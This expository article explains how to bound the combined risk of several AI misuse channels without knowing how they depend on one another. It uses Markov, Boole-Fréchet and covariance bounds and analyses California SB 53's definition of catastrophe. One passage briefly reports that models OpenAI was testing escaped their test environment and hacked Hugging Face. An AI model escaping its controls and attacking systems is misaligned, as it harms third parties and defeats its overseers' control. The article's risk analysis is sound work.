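# Bounding total harm from several AI misuse channels when their dependence is unknown

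## What is to be bounded, and what is unknown

The same language model might help a criminal group break into a hospital's network and help someone else with a step towards a weapon. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the word misuse for all cases in which an AI system assists a human actor in causing harm. Analysts usually estimate the risk of each kind of misuse separately, but whoever decides whether a system is safe enough to release needs to know the combined risk. Combining the estimates usually requires knowing whether a bad year for one kind of misuse tends to be a bad year for the others, and almost nobody has that information.

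If we do not know how the misuse channels depend on one another, we often cannot compute the total harm. We can still bound it by finding a number it cannot exceed, however the channels are connected. Actuaries and financial risk managers have the same problem with floods, fires and loan defaults, and much of the mathematics comes from them.

### Channels and distributions

A misuse channel, which some sources call a "pathway", is one defined route from an AI system, through a human actor, to harm. Each channel should be defined precisely enough that two people would assign the same incident to the same channel. "Cyber misuse" is probably too broad for that. "Extortion of hospitals by criminal groups that use a model to find a way in" is closer to a definition an analyst can use.

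Let Xᵢ be the harm that comes through channel i in a year, for i = 1, …, n. The marginal distribution of Xᵢ gives the probabilities for that harm alone, Fᵢ(x) = P(Xᵢ ≤ x). The joint distribution gives the probabilities for all the harms together, including how they depend on one another, F(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(X₁ ≤ x₁, …, Xₙ ≤ xₙ). The joint distribution determines every marginal, but many different joint distributions share the same marginals.

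Two channels are enough to see this. Suppose each has a 10% chance of a catastrophe in a given year, and nobody knows anything else. The chance that both catastrophes happen in the same year depends on how the channels are related:

- Under independence, what happens in one channel carries no information about the other, and the joint distribution is the product of the marginals. Both catastrophes happen in 10% × 10% = 1% of years.
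- Under perfect positive dependence, also called comonotonicity, all harms are increasing (or at least never decreasing) functions of one variable, so they rise and fall together. Both catastrophes happen in 10% of years, and neither ever happens alone.
- Under perfect negative dependence, one harm rises with the variable and the other falls with it. The two catastrophes never share a year.

Perfect negative dependence is essentially a concept for pairs. If A always moves against B, and B always moves against C, then A and C move together. But any number of rare catastrophes can be mutually exclusive, as long as their probabilities add up to no more than 100%.

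So the chance of both is between 0% and 10%. The upper end is a dependence-free bound, meaning that it holds for every joint distribution with the given marginals. It is also sharp, because some permitted joint distribution attains it. (A bound is also sharp if permitted distributions only come arbitrarily close to it.) "At most 15%" would also be true, but not sharp. Sharp bounds can still be too wide to be useful. The range from 0% to 10% is wide, and only more information about the two channels can narrow it.

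### Why nobody has the joint distribution

One difficulty is the number of unknowns. If each of n channels either has a catastrophe in a given year or does not, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, and describing them takes 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities. The marginals supply n. With ten channels, that is 10 numbers out of 1,023, and this count leaves out the sizes of the harms.

The dependence between channels cannot be reliably estimated from history, because catastrophic cases are rare or absent. If two channels each have a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, both will have one in the same year about once in 10,000 years if they are independent, and about once in 100 years if they are perfectly positively dependent. Ten years without a double catastrophe would be 99.9% likely under independence and 90% likely under perfect dependence. Such a record therefore barely favours one hypothesis over the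 other, even though they differ by a factor of 100 in the probability of a double catastrophe. The calculation also overstates how informative the record is, because it treats the ten years as repeated draws from one unchanging distribution, while AI systems and their users change from year to year.

Smaller incidents are more common than large ones and are somewhat useful for measuring dependence. But two channels can look unrelated in ordinary years and still both cause severe harm in the worst ones, for instance if they share a safeguard that almost never fails.

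The division of labour makes the dependence between channels harder to estimate. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes company policies that set thresholds for specific dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Few people can model both a network intrusion and a biological attack, so separate teams tend to produce the estimates. Each team works from its own evidence and has little reason to record what was happening in the other's channel.

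The marginals are unreliable too. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, called estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable". Two years later, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological misuse too thin to support a quantitative limit even for that one domain. A dependence-free bound removes the error from guessing how channels are connected, but all errors in the marginals carry through to it.

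### Four meanings of "total risk"

"Total risk" can mean at least four things, and dependence between channels affects them differently. In the table, Aᵢ is a catastrophe in channel i during the year, and L is a limit on the combined loss.

| Quantity | In symbols | What one must know about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total harm | E[X₁ + … + Xₙ] | Nothing, provided each channel's own average is right and the harms share a unit |
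| Probability of at least one catastrophe | P(A₁ or … or Aₙ) | How far the catastrophes overlap |
| Probability of several catastrophes | P(two or more of the Aᵢ) | Which catastrophes tend to share a year, and how often |
| Probability that total loss passes a limit | P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > L) | How losses of every size combine, including those too small to be catastrophes |

Expected harm is the average harm over all outcomes, weighted by probability. It is the easiest of the four to obtain but the least informative about disasters, because a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a certainty of 10 deaths have the same expected harm.

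The probabilities of one catastrophe and of several can pull in opposite directions. Hold the marginals fixed and let two catastrophes coincide more often. Years with both become more common, and years with at least one become rarer, since the same number of catastrophes now falls into fewer years. This means that no single assumption about dependence is the cautious one. An analyst who assumes that everything goes wrong together has taken the pessimistic view of the double catastrophe and the optimistic view of whether anything happens at all. (For the latter, the safe ceiling is the sum of the separate probabilities, known as the union bound.)

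Bounding the total loss requires knowing the size of each loss, not only whether an event occurs. Two $600 million losses in the same year exceed an annual limit of $1 billion, though neither does alone. People in finance usually fix a probability, such as 99%, and find the loss that the total will not exceed with that probability (a quantile), rather than fixing a limit and finding the probability of exceeding it.

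Koessler and colleagues advise anyone who sets a risk limit to decide first which scenarios it covers. With several channels, whoever sets the limit must also choose which of these four quantities it applies to, since a limit like "total misuse risk must stay below 1%" does not specify one.

### Three things that go by the name of dependence

In ordinary usage, "these risks are correlated" can describe the risks themselves, the estimates of them, or the way they are sorted into categories.

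Harm can rise in several channels together because of a common cause, which is one event or condition that raises the risk in all of them at once. For example, someone might steal a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that are enough to run the model) and publish a copy without safeguards, making several channels easier to exploit on the same day. Common causes therefore make bad years in different channels cluster. Substitution can have the opposite effect. When one channel becomes harder to exploit, attackers move to another, so harm falls in the first channel and rises in the second. Determining how strong these effects are requires evidence about attackers, models and safeguards.

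Estimates can also err together, even when the events themselves are unrelated. Suppose a cyber team and a biology team both assume that a company's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests, when the true figure is 70%. Then 30% of those requests get through instead of 5%, and if harm is proportional to that share, both estimates are too low by a factor of six. One can find such a link by comparing the assumptions behind the estimates.

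Finally, one incident can be counted under two channels. A ransomware attack on a hospital might appear under both "extortion" and "attacks on critical infrastructure". The two channels would then seem to rise together in the data, and a loss of $300 million would add $600 million to the total. Assigning each incident to one channel, or splitting its harm between them, prevents this double counting but does not address shared causes or shared errors.

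### California's definition of a catastrophe

A probability of catastrophe means little without a definition of catastrophe. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, provides one that uses two figures for harm. The act has been in force since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026) and applies to frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used to train them. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures, according to Anterola and colleagues.

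The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise "from a single incident", and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of the following:

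- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from information that is otherwise publicly accessible in substantially similar form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

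SB 53's two limits are alternatives, and harm under one does not count toward the other, so an incident with 40 serious injuries and $900 million in damage exceeds neither. Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of likelihood and severity. The act gives figures for severity but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material".

The act's list of conduct also doesn't correspond to a list of misuse channels. Help with a weapon is misuse, but a model can evade control without any human wrongdoer. The cyber item covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, so it seems to exclude a hacker who directs a model step by step, whatever the damage. The items can also overlap. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face,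 a platform that hosts AI models. That looks like both an unsupervised cyberattack and an evasion of control, so a tally by item could easily count it twice. The hack fell short in severity, however. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said it did not meet the act's reporting threshold.

The single-incident condition is the most consequential feature. Grammatically it could apply to the property limit alone, but the law firm alert Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to casualties too, which seems the natural reading. An earlier draft set a higher casualty threshold, more than 100 deaths or serious injuries according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, but it counted harm from a "single incident, scheme,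 or course of conduct". Thirty linked attacks that cost $50 million each, $1.5 billion in all, could have exceeded the draft's property limit as one scheme. Under the enacted text, their costs would be added together only if the attacks were one incident, and the act does not define "incident".

An annual total measures something different from SB 53's $1 billion limit, which applies to single incidents. Anterola and colleagues point out this mismatch when they compare SB 53 with an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of damage worldwide each year. A million incidents of $500,000 each would produce that total, though each would be far below $1 billion. A single incident of $1.2 billion would exceed the statutory limit but add only about a quarter of one percent to the total. Because losses cannot be negative, the total exceeds $1 billion in any year when a single incident does.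 The probability that the total exceeds $1 billion is therefore at least as high as the probability that some incident does, and it may be far higher. SB 53's limit thus raises questions about the probability of one or more catastrophes, while a limit on yearly damage raises questions about expected harm or the distribution of the total.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk could change. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom recommended wider incident reporting and a state power to order shutdowns, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), but these are proposals. The act requires a yearly review of its definitions of frontier models and their developers, but not of its definition of catastrophic risk.

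### Three invented channels

Suppose an AI system has three misuse channels, A, B and C. The probability of a catastrophe in a given year is 2% for A, 1% for B and 0.5% for C. These figures are invented, chosen only because they are small, unequal and easy to work with.

A channel has a catastrophe if at least one incident in it during the year kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. These limits come from SB 53, but the example leaves out the statute's list of conduct because harm in all three channels occurs through a human actor. Each incident belongs to exactly one channel, so no incident is counted twice.

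The three percentages are marginal probabilities. Giving the probability of every combination of catastrophes would take seven numbers, and the example has only three. The missing four are the probabilities of A and B happening in the same year, of A and C doing so, of B and C doing so, and of all three doing so.

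## Expected total harm and its exceptions

An analyst can compute the average number of channels with a catastrophe per year without any of the four missing numbers, because dependence affects how often catastrophes fall in the same year but not their average number. For the three invented channels, the average is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.035, or roughly one every 29 years. If the catastrophes never share a year, 3.5% of years have exactly one. If they coincide as often as their probabilities allow, 0.5% of years have three, another 0.5% have two and 1% have one, which also averages 0.035.

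### Why averages add

Let harm X take the values x₁, x₂, … and harm Y the values y₁, y₂, …, and let pᵢⱼ be the joint probability that X = xᵢ and Y = yⱼ. Then:

E[X + Y] = Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢ + yⱼ) pᵢⱼ

= Σᵢ xᵢ (Σⱼ pᵢⱼ) + Σⱼ yⱼ (Σᵢ pᵢⱼ)

= Σᵢ xᵢ P(X = xᵢ) + Σⱼ yⱼ P(Y = yⱼ)

= E[X] + E[Y].

The third line does not depend on how X and Y are related, because summing the joint probabilities over every value of Y gives the marginal probability that X = xᵢ, which is the same for every joint distribution with the given marginals. The result extends to any number of channels by adding them one at a time, and to continuous harm by replacing the sums with integrals. This property, called linearity of expectation, holds whenever the averages are finite, which may not be the case for very heavy-tailed losses.

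A cyber team and a biology team can estimate expected harm separately, and someone else can add up their estimates, as long as both teams use the same unit.

The result also applies to differences. To measure the harm AI adds, Anterola and colleagues subtract each pathway's expected harm without AI from its expected harm with AI, then sum the differences. This requires only the two averages for each pathway, not the joint distribution of the two harms, which is unknowable even in principle because nobody can observe the same year both with and without AI.

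The expected total harm equals the sum of the channels' expected harms, even when their dependence is unknown, provided that the harms are additive, each harm is counted only once, and the average for each channel is correct.

### Harms that make each other worse

A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital probably does more damage during an epidemic, when neighbouring hospitals have no free beds. If X and Y are the harms from each event alone, and I is the extra harm when they coincide, total harm is X + Y + I. Expectations still add, so E[total] = E[X] + E[Y] + E[I], but neither team has estimated E[I], which depends on how often the two events happen in the same year.

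In an invented example, attacks on hospitals kill 100 people in 10% of years, an epidemic kills 1,000 people in 10% of years, and 500 more people die if both happen in the same year. The separate estimates add up to 10 + 100 = 110 expected deaths a year. The two events could coincide in anywhere from 0% to 10% of years, so the interaction adds between 0 and 50 expected deaths a year, and the expected total lies between 110 and 160. If the events are independent, the total is 115.

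Some evidence supports this kind of interaction. In October 2020, ransomware hit a network of American hospitals as a third wave of COVID-19 was building. *Provide Medical Care is in Critical Condition* (2021), an analysis by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, compared the network's hospitals with others over the following months, controlling for date, hospital size and facility type. The attacked hospitals were more likely to have strained intensive care units. In a separate nationwide regression, fuller intensive care units were associated with more excess deaths (deaths above the expected number) two, four and six weeks later.

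The two findings suggest how a cyberattack could lead to deaths, but CISA called its conclusions preliminary and noted that nobody had directly attributed a death to the attack. Because the study compared attacked and unattacked hospitals during the same pandemic, it also does not measure the interaction between the attack and the pandemic, which is how much more harm the attack did than it would have done in an ordinary year.

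Damage can also spread to places that nobody attacked. The American Hospital Association describes a study of a month-long ransomware attack on four hospitals in 2021, during which two neighbouring emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases. An estimate based only on the four attacked hospitals would leave out these effects. If the neighbours had already been full, the diverted patients would presumably have fared worse.

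Interactions can also reduce harm. If two attacks each shut down the same hospital for the same week, the hospital is closed for only one week, so adding their separate harms overstates the total.

The total of two harms is a supermodular function when each harm does more damage the larger the other one is. If the marginal distribution of each harm is fixed, the expected value of any such function is lowest under perfect negative dependence and highest under perfect positive dependence (*Extremal Dependence Concepts*, 2015). An analyst who knows these distributions and how the harms interact, but not how often they coincide, can therefore bound the expected total by computing it at these two extremes.

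### One loss entered twice

When two channels record the same incident, the true total is X + Y − D, where D is the harm that appears in both. Its expectation is E[X] + E[Y] − E[D].

Suppose expected harm is $40 million a year in an extortion channel and $25 million in a critical-infrastructure channel. If no incident appears in both, the expected total is $65 million. If every infrastructure loss is also an extortion loss, the expected total is $40 million. In general, when double counting is the only error in adding the channels, the expected total lies between the largest channel's expected harm and the sum across all channels.

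Even the full joint distribution of X and Y would not show how much harm is counted twice. If $300 million in losses is recorded under each of two channels in the same year, there may have been two attacks or one attack recorded twice. The figures are the same in both cases, so only a list of incidents can distinguish them. This matters for published estimates because some of the cyber pathways that Anterola and colleagues add together can feed into others.

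Entering the same safeguard twice in one channel makes the total too low, unlike entering a loss in two channels, which makes it too high. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break an attack into steps and multiply the steps' probabilities of success. They avoid including steps that can fail in the same ways as an earlier step. If a filter stops half of all attacks and a modeller enters it at two steps, the model lets 25% of attacks through instead of 50%, which halves the estimate of the channel's expected harm.

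### Averages of products

Few channels have enough recorded harm for anyone to take a direct average. Murray and colleagues instead calculate risk as the product of three terms: how often someone starts an attack, how likely the attack is to succeed, and how much damage it does. Anterola and colleagues use the same product. If the terms vary or are uncertain, multiplying their averages can give the wrong average for the product, because the average of a product, unlike that of a sum, depends on how the terms vary together.

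Let N be the number of attempts in a year and S the probability that an attempt succeeds. Expected successes are E[NS]. The covariance of N and S, a common measure of how two quantities vary together, is Cov(N, S) = E[NS] − E[N]E[S]. Rearranging gives

E[NS] = E[N]E[S] + Cov(N, S).

Multiplying the averages is therefore correct only if the covariance is zero, as it is under independence.

In an invented example, the number of attempts is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000, and the success probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. The averages are 505 attempts and a 1.05% success probability.

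| How N and S are related | Combinations that occur | Covariance | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | All four, each in 25% of years | 0 | (0.01 + 0.2 + 1 + 20) / 4 = 5.3 |
| Rise together | 10 attempts at 0.1%, or 1,000 at 2% | +4.7 | (0.01 + 20) / 2 = 10.0 |
| Opposed | 10 attempts at 2%, or 1,000 at 0.1% | −4.7 | (0.2 + 1) / 2 = 0.6 |

The marginals are the same in every row, yet the highest answer is about 17 times the lowest. Either extreme could occur. A more capable model might attract more attackers and help each one succeed, so the two terms would rise together. The terms could instead move in opposite directions if unskilled attackers make many attempts that mostly fail and skilled ones make a few that mostly work.

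No other relationship between N and S can put the average outside this range. Suppose two years have attempts a and b, where a > b, and success probabilities c and d, where c > d. Pairing high with high gives ac + bd, and pairing high with low gives ad + bc. The first sum is larger by (a − b)(c − d). Each swap that pairs the higher values together therefore raises the average, until both terms are in the same order.

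In general, let U be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let F⁻¹(u) be the value that a variable stays at or below with probability u. *Coskewness under dependence uncertainty* (2023) gives the extremes for two variables with marginal distributions F₁ and F₂:

- the highest average product is E[F₁⁻¹(U) F₂⁻¹(U)], when the variables rise together;
- the lowest is E[F₁⁻¹(U) F₂⁻¹(1 − U)], when they are opposed.

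The two corresponding joint distributions are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, named after Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding.

Sometimes an analyst knows only the average and the possible range of each term. *Sharp Lower and Upper Bounds for the Covariance of Bounded Random Variables* (2021) derives the limits on covariance in that case. In the example, the limits are again −4.7 and +4.7, because each term already takes only its two most extreme values. An analyst who knew only that attempts average 505 and range from 10 to 1,000, and that success averages 1.05% and ranges from 0.1% to 2%, would still get the range from 0.6 to 10.0.

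Multiplying averages can be much less accurate when the bad state is rare. Suppose the high values, 1,000 attempts and a 2% success rate, each have a 5% chance instead of 50%. The product of the averages is 59.5 × 0.195%, or about 0.12 successes a year. If the high values always coincide, expected successes are about 1.01 a year, almost nine times as many, compared with less than twice as many in the original example.

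Damage per success adds a third term. If it is $0.1 million or $1.9 million with equal chance, it averages $1 million. Multiplying the three averages gives expected harm of $5.3 million, but if all three terms rise together, expected harm is $19.0 million. The lowest value is harder to find, because three terms cannot each move opposite to the other two. For three terms each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average product is 0.125 if they are independent and 0.25 if they rise together. The minimum is about 0.055, according to a formula that *Coskewness under dependence uncertainty* takes from earlier work by Wang and Wang.

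### The terrorism formula

Terrorism analysts have argued over the same kind of product. The US Department of Homeland Security used the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence, which multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage if it does. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) argued that methods based on this formula could misdirect spending on protection. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) concluded that the formula was inadequate for calculating terrorism risk, because its terms are not usually independent and a change in one can affect the others.

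The same review judged the department's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes to be near the state of the art, although they also multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence. The difference is presumably that a river doesn't look for the weakest levee. (Even floods involve some feedback. The review mentions that better protection encourages people to build on flood plains, which increases the damage when protection fails.)

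Omitting covariance can also rank channels in the wrong order. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, pointed out that one small counterexample is enough to prove this. The invented channel above gives one when compared with a second channel that has a steady 700 attempts a year and a steady 1% success rate, and so 7 expected successes. Multiplying averages ranks the second channel first, because the first gets only 5.3. But if attempts and success rates rise together in the first channel, it has 10.0 expected successes, and a defender who relied on the product of the averages would protect the wrong channel first.

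The usual remedy is to use conditional values, multiplying each number of attempts by the success probability that goes with it. When attempts and success probability rise together, this gives ½ × 10 × 0.1% + ½ × 1,000 × 2% = 10.0, the correct answer. Anterola and colleagues use conditional values for the steps within an attack, where each step's probability assumes that all earlier steps succeeded. The product of these probabilities is exact even if the steps are dependent.

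The National Research Council accepted that conditional distributions could in principle handle dependence between threat, vulnerability and consequence, but not that they could handle the way defenders' choices affect attackers' behaviour. Brown and Cox were more pessimistic. When Barry Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider terrorists' knowledge when estimating the probability of an attack, they answered that analysts cannot condition on knowledge they do not have. That objection seems to apply to AI misuse too, since criminals may find out what a model can do for them before anyone measures it.

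Without conditional values, an analyst can compute the highest and lowest average product for each channel and add the results. Three channels like the one in the table would have between 1.8 and 30.0 expected successes a year in total, compared with 15.9 if attempts and success were independent within each channel. These bounds are sharp, because every channel can be at its own extreme whatever the dependence between channels. Because expectation is linear, an analyst adding expected harms can ignore dependence between channels but still has to account for dependence within each one.

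### From an average to a ceiling on large losses

An expected total does not separate steady losses from rare disasters, but Markov's inequality uses it to limit how likely a disaster can be.

Let T be the total loss, which cannot be negative, and let t be a positive limit. Let J equal 1 in years when T is at least t, and 0 in all other years. Then T ≥ tJ in every year: when J is 1, T is at least t, and when J is 0, the right-hand side is 0. Taking expectations of both sides gives E[T] ≥ t P(T ≥ t), and therefore

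P(T ≥ t) ≤ E[T] / t = (E[X₁] + … + E[Xₙ]) / t.

The bound uses only each channel's expected harm, so it holds however the channels depend on one another. If three channels have expected annual losses of $20 million, $20 million and $10 million, the probability that their total reaches $1 billion in a year is at most 50 / 1,000 = 5%. When T is the number of channels with a catastrophe and t = 1, the inequality becomes the union bound. For the three invented catastrophe probabilities, it shows that the probability of at least one catastrophe is at most 3.5%.

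If only the average is known, the 5% ceiling cannot be lowered, because the total could be exactly $1 billion in 5% of years and zero in the rest. For most distributions, however, the true probability is far below the ceiling. If the total were a steady $50 million, the probability of reaching $1 billion would be zero. If it followed an exponential distribution, a standard model in which larger losses become steadily rarer, the probability would be about 2 in a billion. When the expected total is at or above the limit, the ceiling is 100% or more and therefore uninformative.

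A guarantee from Markov's inequality that total harm has at most a 1% chance of reaching $1 billion in a year requires holding expected harm to $10 million a year. Because the inequality is loose, that limit is sufficient but might be far stricter than necessary. Knowing more about each channel's marginal distribution can give tighter ceilings without any assumption about dependence. *Universal concentration for sums under arbitrary dependence* (Louart and Tan, 2026) derives one from expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst share of cases.

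Markov's inequality requires a nonnegative quantity, so it does not directly apply to the harm that AI adds, which is the loss with AI minus the loss without it. This difference can be negative, for instance in a year when AI helps defenders more than attackers. Koessler and colleagues give an example of a risk limit that caps the increase in the likelihood that cybercriminals using an AI system cause a given amount of damage. Anterola and colleagues leave defensive benefits out of their estimate, but a limit on AI's net effect would have to include them.

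Suppose losses without AI are a steady $50 million a year. With AI they are zero in 95% of years and $1 billion in the other 5%. The average is $50 million in both cases, so the expected added harm is zero. Dividing zero by any limit would suggest that a large increase is impossible, yet in 5% of years losses are $950 million higher than without AI. The proof fails because in the other 95% of years the difference is −$50 million, which is below tJ = 0.

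An analyst can avoid this problem by applying Markov's inequality to the whole loss with AI. Since losses without AI cannot be negative, the added harm can reach t only if the loss with AI does, so its probability is at most the expected loss with AI divided by t. For an increase of $950 million, the bound is 50 / 950, or about 5.3%.

The ceiling can be tightened if the added harm can never fall below a known figure −b. Adding b makes the quantity non-negative, so by Markov's inequality the probability that the added harm reaches t is at most (E[added harm] + b) / (t + b). Here b is $50 million, and the ceiling is (0 + 50) / (950 + 50) = 5%, which equals the true probability.

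## The probability of one catastrophe or several

Markov's inequality limits the probability of at least one catastrophe in the three invented channels to 3.5% a year. It gives no lower limit, and its upper limit of 1.75% for two or more catastrophes is higher than necessary. Inequalities from George Boole and Maurice Fréchet give both lower and upper limits for the probability of at least one catastrophe and of catastrophes in all three channels. Linear programming gives both limits for any other combination.

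### The Boole and Fréchet bounds

Let catastrophes A₁, …, Aₙ have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Whatever their dependence,

max(pᵢ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min(pᵢ).

The proofs are short:

- At least one catastrophe happens whenever the likeliest one does, so its probability is at least the largest pᵢ.
- The ceiling on "at least one" is the union bound, which follows from Markov's inequality.
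- All the catastrophes happen together no more often than the rarest one happens.
- Catastrophe i fails to happen with probability 1 − pᵢ. By the union bound, at least one fails to happen with probability at most n − (p₁ + … + pₙ). In all other years every catastrophe happens, which gives the lower bound on "all".

*Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra, 2026) traces the inequalities for the probability of at least one event to Boole, whose *Laws of Thought* appeared in 1854, and credits Fréchet with showing that they cannot be improved without more information. Fréchet wanted to avoid assuming independence, an assumption he called "so convenient but so narrow" in *Conditions d'existence de systèmes d'événements associés à certaines probabilités* (1940).

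The same note contains a construction that makes sharpness easy to check. Draw a line of length 1 and let each year be a point chosen at random on it. Give every combination of catastrophes its own stretch of the line, as long as its probability. Any non-negative lengths that add up to 1 will do, so every way of arranging the catastrophes on the line is a possible joint distribution. Three arrangements attain the four bounds:

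- If every catastrophe occupies a stretch that starts at 0, the shorter stretches lie inside the longer ones. At least one catastrophe then has the probability of the likeliest, and all of them together have the probability of the rarest. This is perfect positive dependence.
- If the stretches lie end to end, no two catastrophes share a year and the union bound is exact. If they are too long to fit, the remainder starts again at 0, and every year has at least one catastrophe.
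- If the years *without* each catastrophe lie end to end in the same way, "all" has its lowest possible probability.

### The three invented channels

Channels A, B and C have annual catastrophe probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0.5%. If the channels are independent, the probability of no catastrophe in a year is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 = 96.535%, so the probability of at least one is 3.465%.

| Catastrophes in the year | Lowest | Independence | Perfect positive dependence | Highest |
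|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 2% | 3.465% | 2% | 3.5% |
| At least two | 0% | 0.035% | 1% | 1.5% |
| All three | 0% | 0.0001% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The probability of at least two catastrophes in a year is at most 1.5%. Channel A can produce only one a year, so any year with two or more must include a catastrophe in B or C, and by the union bound the probability of such a year is at most 1% + 0.5%. The probability reaches this ceiling only if every catastrophe in B or C coincides with one in A, and catastrophes in B and C never coincide with each other.

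Perfect positive dependence therefore isn't the worst case here, although it would be with only two channels. It puts all of C's catastrophes into years when A and B both already have one, so they add nothing to the number of years with at least two. An analyst who assumed perfect positive dependence would put the probability of at least two at 1%, a third below the true maximum.

Dependence hardly matters for the ceiling on "at least one". For any joint distribution,

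P(at least one) + P(at least two) + P(all three) = 3.5%,

because a year with two catastrophes counts twice on the left, a year with three counts three times, and the average number of catastrophes is 0.035. The union bound thus exceeds the true probability of at least one only by the other two terms. Under independence those terms come to about 0.035%, so someone who wrongly assumes independence understates the probability of at least one by no more than about 1% of its value. (They can overstate it by much more, since the true figure might be 2%.)

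For at least two catastrophes, the ceiling is about 43 times the independent value. Under independence, the probability that two catastrophes both happen is a product of small probabilities, such as 2% × 1%, while the ceiling is a sum of small probabilities. The ratio grows as catastrophes become rarer, and would be about 430 if all three probabilities were ten times smaller. With the original probabilities, the ceiling for all three catastrophes at once is 5,000 times the independent value. Assuming independence is therefore dangerous when bounding the probability of several rare catastrophes together, though it is fairly harmless when bounding the probability of at least one.

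The union bound is less useful when the probabilities are large. Ten channels with a 20% chance each would have an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe if they were independent, but their probabilities add up to 200%, so the bound is an uninformative 100%.

### Any number of coincidences

Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, gives sharp bounds for at least k catastrophes out of n. The ceiling generalises the argument for A, B and C. Set aside the r channels with the highest probabilities, where r is less than k. They can supply at most r catastrophes, so a year with k or more must have at least k − r in the remaining n − r channels. By Markov's inequality,

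P(at least k) ≤ (sum of the n − r lowest probabilities) / (k − r).

This holds for every r from 0 to k − 1. The sharp ceiling is the lowest of the resulting figures, or 100% if they are all above 100%. For two catastrophes in the running example, r = 0 gives 3.5% / 2 = 1.75% and r = 1 gives 1.5% / 1 = 1.5%.

Setting channels aside helps when a few of them are much riskier than the rest. With ten channels at 1% each, the bound on the probability of at least two catastrophes is 5% for r = 0 and 9% for r = 1, so the sharp upper bound is 5%. If the channels were independent, the probability would be 0.43%.

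### The linear program

Sometimes it matters which catastrophes occur, not just whether at least k do. Suppose emergency services could cope with a catastrophe in B or in C, but not with both in the same year, and could not cope with one in A. The event of interest is then "A, or both B and C". Theodore Hailperin showed in 1965 how to find sharp bounds on the probability of any such logical combination with a linear program, which finds the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities.

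The unknowns are the probabilities of the separate combinations, which Kaski and colleagues call Venn atoms because they correspond to the regions of a Venn diagram. Three channels have eight. Write x_AB for the probability of catastrophes in A and B but not in C, x_A for A alone, x₀ for none, and so on. To find the highest probability of at least two catastrophes:

maximise x_AB + x_AC + x_BC + x_ABC

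subject to

x_A + x_AB + x_AC + x_ABC = 0.02

x_B + x_AB + x_BC + x_ABC = 0.01

x_C + x_AC + x_BC + x_ABC = 0.005

x₀ + x_A + x_B + x_C + x_AB + x_AC + x_BC + x_ABC = 1

with all eight unknowns at least 0.

One solution is x_AB = 0.01, x_AC = 0.005, x_A = 0.005 and x₀ = 0.98, with the other four unknowns at zero. The total to be maximised is then 0.015. To confirm that no other solution does better, add the equations for B and C:

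x_B + x_C + x_AB + x_AC + 2x_BC + 2x_ABC = 0.015.

The left-hand side contains everything in the total, some of it twice, plus other terms that cannot be negative. The total therefore cannot exceed 0.015.

This check works for other ceilings too. Each channel gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that whenever the event of interest happens, the weights of the channels with a catastrophe add up to at least 1. The weighted sum of the channels' probabilities is then a valid ceiling. Weights of 0, 1 and 1 for A, B and C give 1.5%, while weights of ½ each give Markov's 1.75%. *The upper copula capacity* (Côté and Wang, 2026) presents a more general version, due to Hans Kellerer, in which each channel's weight can vary with the size of its harm. Readers who doubt a published ceiling can ask for its weights and check them by hand.

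For the emergency services, the four equations stay the same, but the sum to maximise becomes x_A + x_AB + x_AC + x_ABC + x_BC. Its highest value is 2.5%, which occurs when C's catastrophes always coincide with B's and never with A's. Its lowest value is 2%, and independence gives 2.005%.

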